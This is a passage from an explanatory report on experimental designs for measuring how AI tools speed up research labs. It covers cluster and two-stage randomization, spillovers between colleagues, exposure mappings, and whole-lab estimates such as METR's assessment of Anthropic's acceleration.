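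Two details of the assignment matter less. If the lab lets exactly half of its clusters keep AI, instead of tossing a coin for each, a cluster with AI has slightly fewer AI clusters around it than a cluster without AI does. With *K* clusters of equal size, this lowers the estimate to 40 + 30[*w* − (1 − *w*)/(*K* − 1)], or 56.7 with ten clusters at *w* = 0.6. If 90% of clusters keep AI, the averages change to 169 and 111, but the difference is still 58. But a lab with 25 teams would then have only two or three without AI, and one unlucky project could decide the result.

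### What do clusters cost in precision?

People on the same team share a manager, a project and a good deal of luck. If a hardware delay halts the project, everyone's output falls at once, so eight teammates provide less information than eight unrelated people. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in output that lies between clusters. With *m* people in each cluster, the variance of the estimate grows by the design effect,

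1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For 200 researchers in 25 teams of eight, ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.7, so the experiment is about as informative as one with 118 independent researchers. If ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.1 and the equivalent falls to 65 researchers. A lab could estimate ρ from past output before deciding.

The design effect also determines how much contamination justifies randomizing clusters. If a fraction *k* of withheld researchers get AI's full effect, individual assignment needs 1/(1 − *k*)² times as many people. This equals a design effect *D* when *k* = 1 − 1/√*D*. If clusters prevent contamination completely, they need the smaller sample once *k* passes about 23% at *D* = 1.7, or 43% at *D* = 3.1.

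That comparison covers only how many people it takes to detect an effect. A lab that wants to measure the total effect also has to consider how far the estimate would be from the truth. In the next table, the 200 researchers' output has a standard deviation of 50 and ρ is 0.1. The values of *w* are guesses that rise with cluster size. The typical error is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error.

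| Unit of assignment | *w* | Bias if *c* = 30 | Standard error | Typical error if *c* = 30 | Typical error if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 individuals | 0 | −30 | 7.1 | 30.8 | 8.7 |
| 25 clusters of 8 | 0.6 | −12 | 9.2 | 15.1 | 9.4 |
| 10 clusters of 20 | 0.8 | −6 | 12.0 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| 4 clusters of 50 | 0.9 | −3 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 17.2 |

When spillovers are large, randomizing clusters halves the error even if some spillover crosses between them. When colleagues' AI adds only 5 units, individual assignment is most accurate, because clustering adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. Clusters of eight become better than individual assignment once *c* is above about 6.5, or about 11 if ρ is 0.3. With four very large clusters, independent coin tosses would put all of them in the same condition one time in eight, leaving no comparison group.

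Viviano and colleagues derived a general rule for this trade-off. The largest possible bias is the size of the strongest spillover times the average share of links that leave the cluster, while the variance grows with the sum of the squared cluster sizes. Suppose outcomes range from −1 to 1 and half of everyone's links lead outside their cluster. Clusters are then worth using if spillovers could be as large as 0.23 with 100 clusters, or 0.10 with 500. For a yes-or-no outcome on Facebook, the threshold was only 0.003 because there are so many users. With 25 teams and 40% of links leading outside, it is 0.44. The rule is more cautious than the table because it allows for the worst case, in which everyone in a cluster has the same extreme outcome.

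Uneven clusters can greatly reduce precision in a small lab. If 60 of the 200 researchers work on one flagship model and the rest form 20 groups of seven, the sum of the squared cluster sizes is as large as with about nine equal clusters. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020) found in *Network experimentation at scale* that uneven clusters at Facebook often captured interference better than even ones with no loss of precision. But Facebook had a very large number of clusters, so no single one could dominate. Karrer and colleagues also adjusted for differences between clusters, which made the estimates much more precise. A lab could similarly adjust for each team's output from before the experiment.

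Another way to gain precision is to assign each cluster more than once, as in a switchback experiment. In the *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme*, a trial of ways to prevent infections after abdominal surgery, each hospital site is re-randomized every day, and all its patients that day receive the same care. Research teams would need much longer periods. If 25 teams were re-randomized every two months, the lab would get 150 assignments in a year, but the effects of one condition would carry over into the next period, as in any switchback.

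### Individual and cluster assignment compared at Airbnb

Medical trials give mixed evidence that randomizing clusters rather than individuals changes the results. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* cites 14 trials of hip protectors, in which cluster trials showed large benefits while individually randomized trials with suspected contamination gave inconsistent results. It also cites 34 trials of enhanced care for depression, in which effects were very similar under the two designs. But these trials also differed in ways other than how they were randomized, so using both kinds of assignment in the same experiment is more informative.

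*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that used both individual and cluster randomization on Airbnb over six days in March 2019. The company charged guests higher fees on some listings and lower fees on others. The researchers grouped listings into clusters of up to 1,000, putting together those that people tended to view in the same search session, since these compete for the same guests. In a random quarter of the clusters, they randomly assigned each listing to higher or lower fees separately. In the rest, they randomly assigned each whole cluster to one or the other.

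| | Individual assignment | Cluster assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Coin tosses | 647,377 | 5,960 |
| Effect of higher fees on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Assigning listings individually exaggerated the harm from higher fees. Assigning them in clusters reduced the estimate by about 20% (±9 percentage points). Holtz and colleagues think that guests who saw both kinds of listing moved their bookings to the cheaper ones, which was harder when all the similar listings had the higher fee. Some guests must still have compared listings across clusters, so 20% is a lower bound on the bias. Researchers who compete for computing time are in much the same position as these listings.

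Cluster assignment needed three times as many listings to reach a similar standard error. The figures in the table imply a design effect of only about 2.6, even though the average cluster had 328 listings, so ρ was roughly 0.005 after adjustment for earlier bookings. With ρ = 0.1, clusters of that size would have a design effect of 34. Airbnb could use big clusters because outcomes for listings in the same cluster were only weakly correlated after that adjustment. The outcomes of eight people working on the same model are unlikely to be so weakly correlated.

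The quality of the clusters may also have mattered. Clustering removed 26% of the estimate in areas where listings that people viewed together mostly shared a cluster, compared with 15% elsewhere, but this difference could easily be chance. Holtz and colleagues also showed that experimenters can use an imperfect measure of influence, such as shared views, to choose between two sets of clusters. Their proof only applies if a higher score always means a stronger influence, which would often not be true of message counts in a lab.

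They proved that in a linear model, cluster assignment never increases the bias as long as all the spillovers have the same sign. A lab could easily have both positive and negative spillovers. Suppose a researcher's own AI adds 40 units, help from teammates with AI adds another 40, and competition for machines across the lab takes away 30 when everyone has AI. The total effect of giving everyone AI is then 50. Individual assignment gives an estimate of 40, which is 10 too low. If the help stays within teams but the competition crosses them, team assignment gives 80, which is 30 too high. Giving each team its own fixed share of the machines would keep the competition within teams too and bring the estimate to 50, if the lab can tolerate the quotas.

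Karrer and colleagues report that Facebook runs individual and cluster assignment side by side by default, so its engineers can check afterward whether clustering was worthwhile. A lab of 200 people would struggle to do this. With 100 people under each kind of assignment, the difference between the estimates of 40 and 58 would be 18 units, and the standard error of that difference would be about 16.

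### Shared code, split jobs and reorganizations

Many AI companies keep most of their code in one repository, which connects everyone at the company. If all 30 units of spillover come from tools in that repository, the other seven people in Ana's cluster contribute only about 3.5% of her exposure, and cluster assignment gives an estimate of 41. If half of the spillover comes through the repository and 90% of the rest stays inside her cluster, the estimate is 54. The problem is worse at larger labs because, as Eckles and colleagues point out, with clusters of a fixed size, the number of pairs inside clusters grows in proportion to the population, while the number of all pairs grows with its square.

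A lab could give the two conditions separate copies of the code, so that new AI-written changes never reach the clusters without AI. As with a frozen codebase, those clusters would miss some improvements made without AI, and someone would have to merge the copies when the experiment ended. Both copies would still contain code that AI wrote before the experiment, so even an experiment with completely separate clusters couldn't measure the benefit of that code.

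People who work on several projects create a different difficulty. If Ana spends three days a week on evaluation and two on data, her two projects may end up in opposite conditions. The experimenters could merge them into one cluster, but if each of 25 projects shares one person with the next, merging would turn the whole lab into a single cluster. They could let her use AI on one project only, but what she learned there would carry over to the other. Leaving her out of the analysis wouldn't stop her from passing on results and code. The least disruptive choice is probably to assign her to the condition of the project where she spends most of her time and count her time on the other as leakage. If many people in the lab split their time this way, the experimenters need to redraw the clusters.

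Clusters also go out of date. Karrer and colleagues report that Facebook's system recalculates its clusters regularly because new users and changing friendships make them less accurate. Switching a population to new clusters requires stopping every experiment running on it. Similarly, a lab that reorganizes halfway through a six-month experiment would have to either stop the experiment or continue with clusters that no longer match how people work. If a quarter of the exposure inside clusters moves outside, *w* falls from 0.6 to 0.45 and the estimate drops from 58 to 53.5.

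The lab also has to decide whether people who switch teams keep their original AI access. If they do, someone who leaves a team without AI may become the only researcher without it on their new team. If access instead depends on the current team, people have a reason to ask for a transfer, and managers have a reason to move their best engineers to teams with AI. Analyzing everyone by their original cluster prevents these moves from making the groups unequal, but it also dilutes the measured effect.

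The table compares the four units of assignment in the invented lab of 200 researchers, where the true total effect is 70. Both kinds of cluster have eight members.

| Unit | Estimate | Precision | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 40, or less if AI on one task speeds up later ones | Highest, because people are compared with themselves | Carry-over, missing tasks and work done while an agent runs | AI's effect on short, separate tasks |
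| Individual | 40 | That of 200 independent people | Colleagues' AI still reaches the withheld group | What one person loses without AI in a lab full of it |
| Reporting team | 50.5 if *w* = 0.35 | That of 118 people if ρ = 0.1, or 65 if ρ = 0.3 | Close collaborators may report to different managers | The total effect, where teams work mostly on their own |
| Project cluster | 58 if *w* = 0.6 | The same for equal ρ, but people who share a project may have a higher ρ | Hard to draw, and soon out of date | The total effect, where work crosses team boundaries |

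## Can an experiment measure spillovers instead of preventing them?

Cluster experiments try to prevent spillovers by withholding AI from whole teams. Experimenters can also measure spillovers, by withholding AI from everyone in some teams and from only some members of others. Comparing people without AI across the two kinds of team shows how colleagues' AI affects someone who has none.

### Randomizing in two stages

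In a two-stage design, the experimenters first randomly assign each team a share of members who will keep AI, such as 0, 50% or 100%. They then randomly choose which members keep it. Economists call this a randomized saturation design. Hudgens and Halloran analyzed it in their 2008 article, which also defined direct and indirect effects.

Suppose no spillovers cross between teams, and a team without AI produces what it would in an AI-free lab. In the invented lab where *c* = 30, average output per researcher would then be as follows.

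| Treated share of the team | Researchers without AI | Researchers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 50% | 115 | 155 |
| 100% | – | 170 |

In the mixed teams, researchers with AI produce 40 units more than their teammates without it, which is the direct effect. Researchers without AI produce 15 units more in mixed teams than in teams with no AI, which is the spillover from half of their colleagues having it. The total effect is 70 units, the difference between the last row and the first.

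An experiment that randomized only whole teams would find the 70, and one that gave AI to half of every team would find the 40. *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) points out that neither design can identify spillovers, because the first gives everyone on a team the same access and the second never varies how many teammates have AI.

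Experimenters can also use the mixed teams to find out who benefits from colleagues' AI. In the lab where it helps only people who have AI themselves, treated researchers would again average 155 in mixed teams and 170 in fully treated ones, but researchers without AI would average 100 in mixed teams instead of 115. From this comparison, the experimenters could learn that an ordinary withholding experiment would be nearly unbiased in that lab.

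Testing more shares of teammates with AI could show experimenters whether spillovers grow steadily or appear only once most of a team has AI, but it would leave fewer teams at each share. Baird and colleagues proved that varying the share makes the basic comparison between treated people and untreated clusters less precise. Their analysis also assumes that average output depends on how many teammates have AI, not on which ones. If one engineer maintains all of a team's tools, the team's result could depend heavily on whether that engineer keeps AI, though random selection evens this out over many teams.

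### A French program that helped some job seekers and harmed others

The best-known use of this design is *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012), a study of job counseling in France. Private agencies offered intensive help to graduates under 30 who had struggled to find work for at least six months. The worry was that people with a counselor would take jobs that others would have found.

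Crépon and colleagues sorted 235 local labor markets into 47 groups of five similar markets. Within each group, they randomly assigned each market a different share of people to receive the offer: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose who would receive it in each market. Only 35% of those who received the offer enrolled.

The main results cover 11,806 people who were not working at the start. Eight months later, those with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people without one in the same markets, which is the effect an ordinary experiment would have measured. But the people without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than job seekers in markets with no program at all. An offer therefore improved someone's chances by only about 0.4 points compared with having no program in the area, and this gain was not statistically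 significant.

The evidence of harm is not very strong either, because the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level. Crépon and colleagues calculated that for every 1,000 people who enrolled, 36 found stable jobs because of the program, while 48 of the roughly 2,300 untreated people around them missed out on one. They warn against taking the net loss too seriously, because its margin of error includes zero. The harm was greatest in the weakest labor markets, where people without an offer were 7.7 points less likely to have a stable job. After a year, the program's benefits had disappeared.

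Researchers who compete for computing time are in a similar position. In a two-stage experiment, someone without AI in a mixed team would produce less than people in teams with no AI. But the French labor markets were fairly separate, and only 17% of eligible young people who found a job had to move for it. Teams that share one computing queue are not separate, so crowding by researchers with AI would also slow down the teams without AI.

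Even with 235 markets, Crépon and colleagues couldn't tell whether the harm grew with the treated share. People without an offer lost an estimated 1.2 points in markets where the treated share was 25%, 2.6 points at 50% and 3.9 points at 75%. But the standard errors were between 1.5 and 2.5 points, and the differences between the three estimates were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.51).

One reason is that the eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average. Raising the share of graduates with an offer from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job seekers with an offer by less than 10 percentage points. Similarly, if most of the AI output that a lab team uses comes from shared agent pipelines, taking AI away from half of its members would change their exposure by much less than half.

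### Measuring each researcher's exposure

Where work constantly crosses team boundaries, experimenters can describe each researcher's contact with AI individually. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, call the rule for doing this an exposure mapping. It takes the list of who has AI, together with facts about one researcher, and gives that researcher an exposure:

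*D*ᵢ = *f*(*z*, θᵢ),

where θᵢ contains the facts, such as whose code researcher *i* runs. The no-interference assumption is the special case in which the exposure is just *z*ᵢ, the researcher's own access. At the other extreme, every possible list would give each researcher a different exposure, and the experimenters would have nothing to compare. They have to choose something in between.

For example, a lab could use the same records that help it draw clusters to estimate how much Ana's work depends on each colleague. Suppose Ben accounts for 50% of that dependence, Carla for 30% and a third colleague, Dev, for 20%. If Ben and Dev have AI and Carla doesn't, Ana's exposure through colleagues is 70%. The lab could class exposure above 50% as high and the rest as low. It could then compare four groups, since people with AI and people without it can each have high or low exposure.

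Randomizing access doesn't give everyone the same chance of high exposure. Suppose AI has no effect in a lab where each researcher independently has a 90% chance of getting it. Half of the researchers have two close colleagues and produce 100 units each, and the other half have ten and produce 150. If high exposure means that at least 80% of a person's close colleagues have AI, 81% of the first group and 93% of the second will have high exposure. People with high exposure then average 126.7 units and the others 113.5, a false spillover of 13 units.

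The solution, as in graph cluster randomization, is to weight each person by one divided by their probability of the exposure they received. Both averages then become 125. Aronow and Samii suggest estimating the probabilities by simulating the random assignment many times and counting how often each person gets each exposure. About 10,600 simulations would keep the resulting bias below 0.5%, even if someone's chance of an exposure were 1 in 2,000.

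As with clusters, the map should be based on records from before the experiment. Otherwise people could change their own exposure by relying more on colleagues, and the comparison would no longer be random. Later records are still useful for checking whether the map was realistic.

An experiment can't estimate the effect of an exposure that nobody could have received. If the engineers who maintain the lab's shared code always keep AI, no assignment produces a researcher with zero exposure, so the experiment can't estimate the total effect. Aronow and Samii also note that their confidence intervals require each person's access to affect only a limited number of others. One engineer whose code everyone runs would violate that condition. Such problems are common in closely connected groups, and Nandy, Basu and colleagues observe in *A/B Testing in Dense Large-Scale Networks* that most existing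 methods perform worse as networks get denser.

### What if the map is wrong?

The method's guarantees hold only if the map includes every route by which colleagues' AI affects a researcher. Suppose half of the 30 units of spillover come from shared code and half from conversation, but the experimenters map only code. If people's code contacts and conversation partners are unrelated, and a separate coin toss decides each person's access, comparing full exposure with none will find 15 units. If whole teams get AI together, the estimate will be closer to 30, because Ana's code contacts and conversation partners get it at the same time. The experimenters would then credit shared code with a benefit that came partly from conversation.

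Sävje's *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) distinguishes using a map to define the effect of interest from assuming that nothing outside the map matters. Experimenters can do the first without the second. The 15 units are then a legitimate answer to a narrower question about colleagues whose code a researcher runs, when the lottery decides which other contacts have AI. They shouldn't be presented as everything that colleagues' AI contributes.

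Even a correct map can mislead a lab that is deciding who should have AI, as the title of *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking* (2024) suggests. Suppose half of a lab's researchers have one close colleague and gain 10 units if that colleague has AI. The other half have 20 close colleagues and lose 1 unit for each one with AI, because they review those colleagues' code. Giving AI to one close colleague of each researcher would add 4.5 units on average. But if everyone had AI, the first group would gain 10 units each and the second would lose 20, an average loss of 5 units from spillovers.

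### LinkedIn's test for spillovers

A lab might first want to know whether spillovers exist. Saveski, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Detecting Network Effects*, developed a test that doesn't require a map of who affects whom. As in the Airbnb experiment, the experimenters randomize individuals within a random subset of clusters and randomize the remaining clusters as whole units. They then estimate the treatment's effect separately from each group of clusters. Without interference, the two estimates should differ only by chance, so a large difference is evidence of spillovers.

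The test is valid even if the clusters are wrong, but bad clusters make it less likely to detect spillovers. *Testing for arbitrary interference on experimentation platforms* (Pouget-Abadie, Saint-Jacques and colleagues, 2019) showed that in a linear model, the expected difference is roughly the strength of the spillover times the share of people's contacts inside their own cluster.

Saveski and colleagues tried the test on two changes to how LinkedIn ranks posts in users' feeds. A user with a better feed might comment more, which would give that user's contacts more to read.

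| | August 2016 | November 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of LinkedIn users | 20% | 36% |
| Clusters | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Length | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| *p*-value for spillovers | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| *p*-value after subtracting earlier engagement | 0.42 | 0.048 |

In both experiments, the estimate from randomizing clusters was higher, as one would expect if users made each other more active. But only one of the four results was significant, and there are reasons to doubt it. The difference and standard deviation that Saveski and colleagues print for that result imply a *p*-value of about 0.57, so there may be an error in the table. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues also report a *p*-value of 0.048, but for an experiment that began in August with 3,000 clusters. Both papers also describe a more cautious version of the test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the chance variation. It requires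 a difference of about 4.5 standard errors, while the reported *p*-value corresponds to about 2. LinkedIn's experiments are therefore more useful as a demonstration of how to run the test than as evidence of spillovers on the site.

A lab would have far less data. In the invented lab of 200 researchers, where the expected difference is little larger than its standard error, the test would detect spillovers only about a fifth of the time. Pouget-Abadie and colleagues simulated their test with only 40 clusters. When 40% of contacts were inside clusters and spillovers were a fifth as large as the direct effect, the test detected them 99.9% of the time. But each cluster had 1,000 members, and 40 research teams of eight would have less than 1% as many people in total. The simulation also left out the shared luck that makes teammates' output rise and fall together.

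The test can also miss large spillovers. If the spillovers come from tools that the whole lab uses, both ways of randomizing give almost the same estimate, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that colleagues' AI doesn't matter.

### What could a lab with a few dozen teams run?

Suppose a lab has 24 teams of eight, output has a standard deviation of 50, and a tenth of the variation lies between teams. The lab could assign eight teams to each of the three shares in the first example. Or it could take AI away from everyone in eight teams and from two people in each of the other 16. Either way, 96 of the 192 researchers lose AI. If no spillovers crossed between teams, the estimates would be as follows.

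| | Shares of 0, 50% and 100% | Shares of 0 and 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect (standard error) | 40 (11.9) | 40 (9.7) |
| Spillover on researchers without AI | 15 (13.0) | 22.5 (12.3) |
| Treated researchers in the highest-share teams, compared with teams without AI | 70 (11.5) | 62.5 (10.3) |
| Chance of detecting the spillover | 21% | 45% |

The second design is probably better for a lab that mainly wants to know how much people without AI benefit from colleagues who have it. The spillover is larger when three quarters of a team have AI, and more teams provide evidence about it. The lab gives up observing a team in which everyone has AI, though 62.5 is already close to the total effect of 70. Adjusting for each person's earlier output would also help. If that removed half of the variance, the chance of detecting the spillover would rise from 45% to about 73%.

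Leakage between teams would undo much of this. If only 60% of a researcher's exposure comes from inside the team, the expected spillover estimate falls from 22.5 to 13.5, and the chance of detecting it without the adjustment falls to about 19%. The best share of each team to treat may also change. *Optimizing Randomized and Deterministic Saturation Designs under Interference* (2022), which allows spillovers between clusters, found that the best design may neither treat whole clusters nor treat the same share of each. As in any cluster experiment, the value of code that AI had already written couldn't be measured, whatever shares were chosen.

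With so few teams, the usual formulas for margins of error may be unreliable. The experimenters could use a randomization test instead. To test for spillovers on people without AI, they would pick two members at random from each AI-free team and compare them with the two people without AI in each mixed team. They would then shuffle the labels "AI-free" and "mixed" among the teams thousands of times and count how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Statisticians are still working on such methods, as in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026). The test is valid even with very few teams, but it can't make up for the lack of data. With three teams of each kind, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the one-sided *p*-value can't be lower than 5%.

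An exposure map could support a useful second analysis of the same experiment, provided the experimenters fix the map in advance. This analysis doesn't require the lab to withhold AI any further, and it might show whether spillovers come mainly through code or through people. The map would be a poor basis for the main result in a lab where everyone shares one codebase.

A lab that refuses to take AI away from whole teams can instead vary the share of researchers who have it between large groups. *Policy design in experiments with unknown interference* (Viviano and Rudder, 2023) presents a method for a small number of large clusters, which compares pairs of clusters with different chances of treatment. For instance, a lab could give AI to 85% of one division and 95% of a similar one. In the lab where *c* = 30, average output would be 159.5 in the first division and 166.5 in the second. Dividing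 the difference of 7 by the difference in shares, 0.10, gives the total effect of 70, although only a tenth of the researchers lost AI.

That result depends on the linear model. In the lab where AI helps only AI users, the same calculation gives 94. That is the right figure for a director who wants to extend access slightly, but it overstates the total effect, which is 70. The estimate would also be very noisy. With 100 people in each division, the difference of 7 units has a standard error of at least 7, and dividing by 0.1 gives an estimate of 70 with a standard error of at least 70.

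Repeating the two-share experiment would improve precision more. If the lab randomized its 24 teams again every two months for a year, it would have 144 team assignments, and the chance of detecting the spillover would be about 76% even if 40% of exposure came from outside the team. This assumes that nothing carries over between periods, which is unrealistic for AI-written code. The lab would also lose about a fifth of its output for the year, because half of its researchers would be working without AI at any time.

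## Can whole-lab evidence recover what comparisons between colleagues miss?

Cluster experiments measure the total effect only if AI's influence stays within each cluster. When everyone at a company runs the same code, reads the same results and waits for the same machines, only a cluster containing the whole company comes close to meeting this condition. Some influence still passes between companies, since researchers read rival labs' papers and labs hire each other's staff. But a study of the whole lab captures all spillovers from Ben to Ana, because both work there.

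When a whole lab uses AI, it has no colleagues without AI to serve as a comparison, so a study has to compare the lab with its own past or with other labs. Suppose a lab's models gained 10 points a year on some index before its researchers had agents, and 20 points a year afterward. Over the same period, the lab also bought more computing power, hired a hundred people and changed how it trains its models. All these changes contributed to the doubling, so finding AI's share requires estimating the effects of the others and subtracting them.

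### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff spent just over eleven weeks inside the company, finishing in late October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and took no payment. It received internal data including benchmark scores for internal models, training compute and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds it up, according to a passage from the assessment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Lorica notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

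METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

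That interval holds only for one method of analysis. Other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on which models are included, because a lab finishes far fewer models than its researchers finish tasks, so a few models can change it. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that this reading is no longer possible once the unreleased models are added.

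The estimate includes every spillover inside Anthropic, through code, advice, finished results or competition for machines, with harmful spillovers subtracted from helpful ones. METR's fixed-task pilot, in which people worked on an isolated script, left all of these out. The estimate also includes the effects of shared agents, which an experiment that varied individuals' access would miss. Those effects matter in a research organization where agents work 19 hours for every hour people do.

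However, the earlier period is not an AI-free baseline, because Anthropic's staff had Claude Code for its last eight months and chatbots before that. Suppose 30% of the invented lab where *c* = 30 had AI in the earlier period and everyone has it now. Average output would have risen from 121 to 170, a ratio of 1.40, while the true whole-lab ratio is 1.70.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

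METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's extra help would have been 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.67. Other plausible inputs give quite different answers.

| Current pace relative to the earlier period | AI's multiplier if it caused 80% of the increase | AI's multiplier if it caused 50% |
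|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 |

Readers can't check the 80%. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version. Without random assignment, separating AI's effect from other causes depends on METR's judgment about evidence that the public can't see.

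Anthropic, which has seen all the evidence, was also unsure. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

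METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this kind explains a lot of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labor includes work by AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more machines to run their experiments. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If compute grows in step with labor, labor contributes 55% of their joint effect (on a logarithmic scale). If that joint effect is what makes up METR's 80%, AI's own share falls to 44%. Tadepalli likewise puts it below half.

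Whether to subtract that compute depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the machines because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, it wouldn't have bought them without AI. A forecaster who wants to know how AI affected Anthropic's progress should then count the machines' contribution as part of AI's effect. A regulator considering limits on research compute, which Tadepalli's argument favors, needs separate estimates of the effects of AI and compute.

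In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist raises another doubt about METR's assessment. The argument compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's public scores on the Epoch index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents at the time because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate also roughly doubled, but in late 2025, and nostalgebraist asks why reasoning training wouldn't explain this increase too.

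This probably explains part of the initial change, and METR also thought that factors other than AI had contributed in late 2025. METR's 80% applies to the current pace, though, and a new training method could start an acceleration that AI then sustains. OpenAI has agents too and its progress hasn't doubled a second time, but it may be too early to conclude from this that agents can't matter much. OpenAI's median researcher still used agents only modestly at the start of 2026, and public scores leave out its newest internal models.

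### A lab's pace and its researchers' speed

Even a correct whole-lab figure isn't directly comparable with the result of a withholding experiment, because METR measured how fast models improve, while an experiment would measure how much researchers produce.

Cotra argues that if AI doubles the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which researchers don't produce, so their algorithmic discoveries would have to come perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Discoveries require both labor and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important and the computing power doesn't grow any faster than before, labor has to rise by the square of that speedup, or 4 to 9 times. And as researchers use up the easier ideas, they need still more labor to keep up the new pace. Cotra estimates that labor has to rise roughly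 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about 12.

Tadepalli's assumption leads to a much smaller number. If compute for experiments grows in step with labor, doubling both doubles software progress. So a lab whose pace has doubled could have researchers who are twice or ten times as productive. An experiment that found a ratio of 4 wouldn't contradict METR, and the difference between 4 and 2 wouldn't measure spillovers.

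The "serial labor acceleration" defined in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is a better match for the total effect. An acceleration of 4 means that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical employees do four hours of work in every hour, without AI. This measure includes the spillovers between employees because they all lose AI together in the thought experiment. No lab can run that experiment, so people have to infer the number from the lab's pace or guess it.

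### The same employees before and after

A lab can also follow individuals over time. Wilmers and colleagues found that individual Anthropic employees' output rose after they adopted new AI tools. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the comparison covered 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who didn't, and that the adopters added much more code afterward. Agent-written code was no more likely than human-written code to be deleted or reverted later.

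Following the same person over time removes lasting differences such as skill, but it doesn't remove spillovers, because colleagues are adopting AI over the same months. Suppose Ana gains access to AI over a period when the share of her lab with access rises from 30% to 80%. In the two labs from earlier, where a researcher's own access adds 40 units and colleagues' access adds *c*, the results would be as follows.

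| | *c* = 30 | *c* = −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Ana's output | +55 | +30 |
| Change in output of someone who never adopts | +15 | −10 |
| Difference between the two changes | 40 | 40 |
| True total effect | 70 | 20 |

Ana's before-and-after figure includes only the spillovers that arrived while she was adopting, so it measures neither the direct effect nor the total effect. Subtracting the change for non-adopters removes other influences that affected both groups equally, such as a new cluster of processors, but it also removes the spillovers. Because the study has a comparison group, which METR's assessment lacks, it mostly misses the effect that whole-lab evidence is meant to recover.

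Another problem, which Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, is that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. If Ana started using agents because she had just joined a project that needed a lot of new code, she would have written more code even without them.

### What does eight times as much code imply?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024, but it calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies about research.

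Research requires code and other work, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Kwa's simplest model combines them as

*R* = *C*^α × *N*^(1−α),

where *R* is research output, *C* is code, *N* is everything else and α is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code grows by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, research grows by *M*^α. With *M* = 8 and α = 0.5, that is √8, or about 2.8. Eight times as much code therefore corresponds to less than three times as much research, even if every new line is as useful as an old one.

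The result stays near 2.8 whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, people move their time from coding to other work, so coding must have become at least 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. A smaller gain in speed is enough if code is a good substitute, because people then spend more of their time coding.

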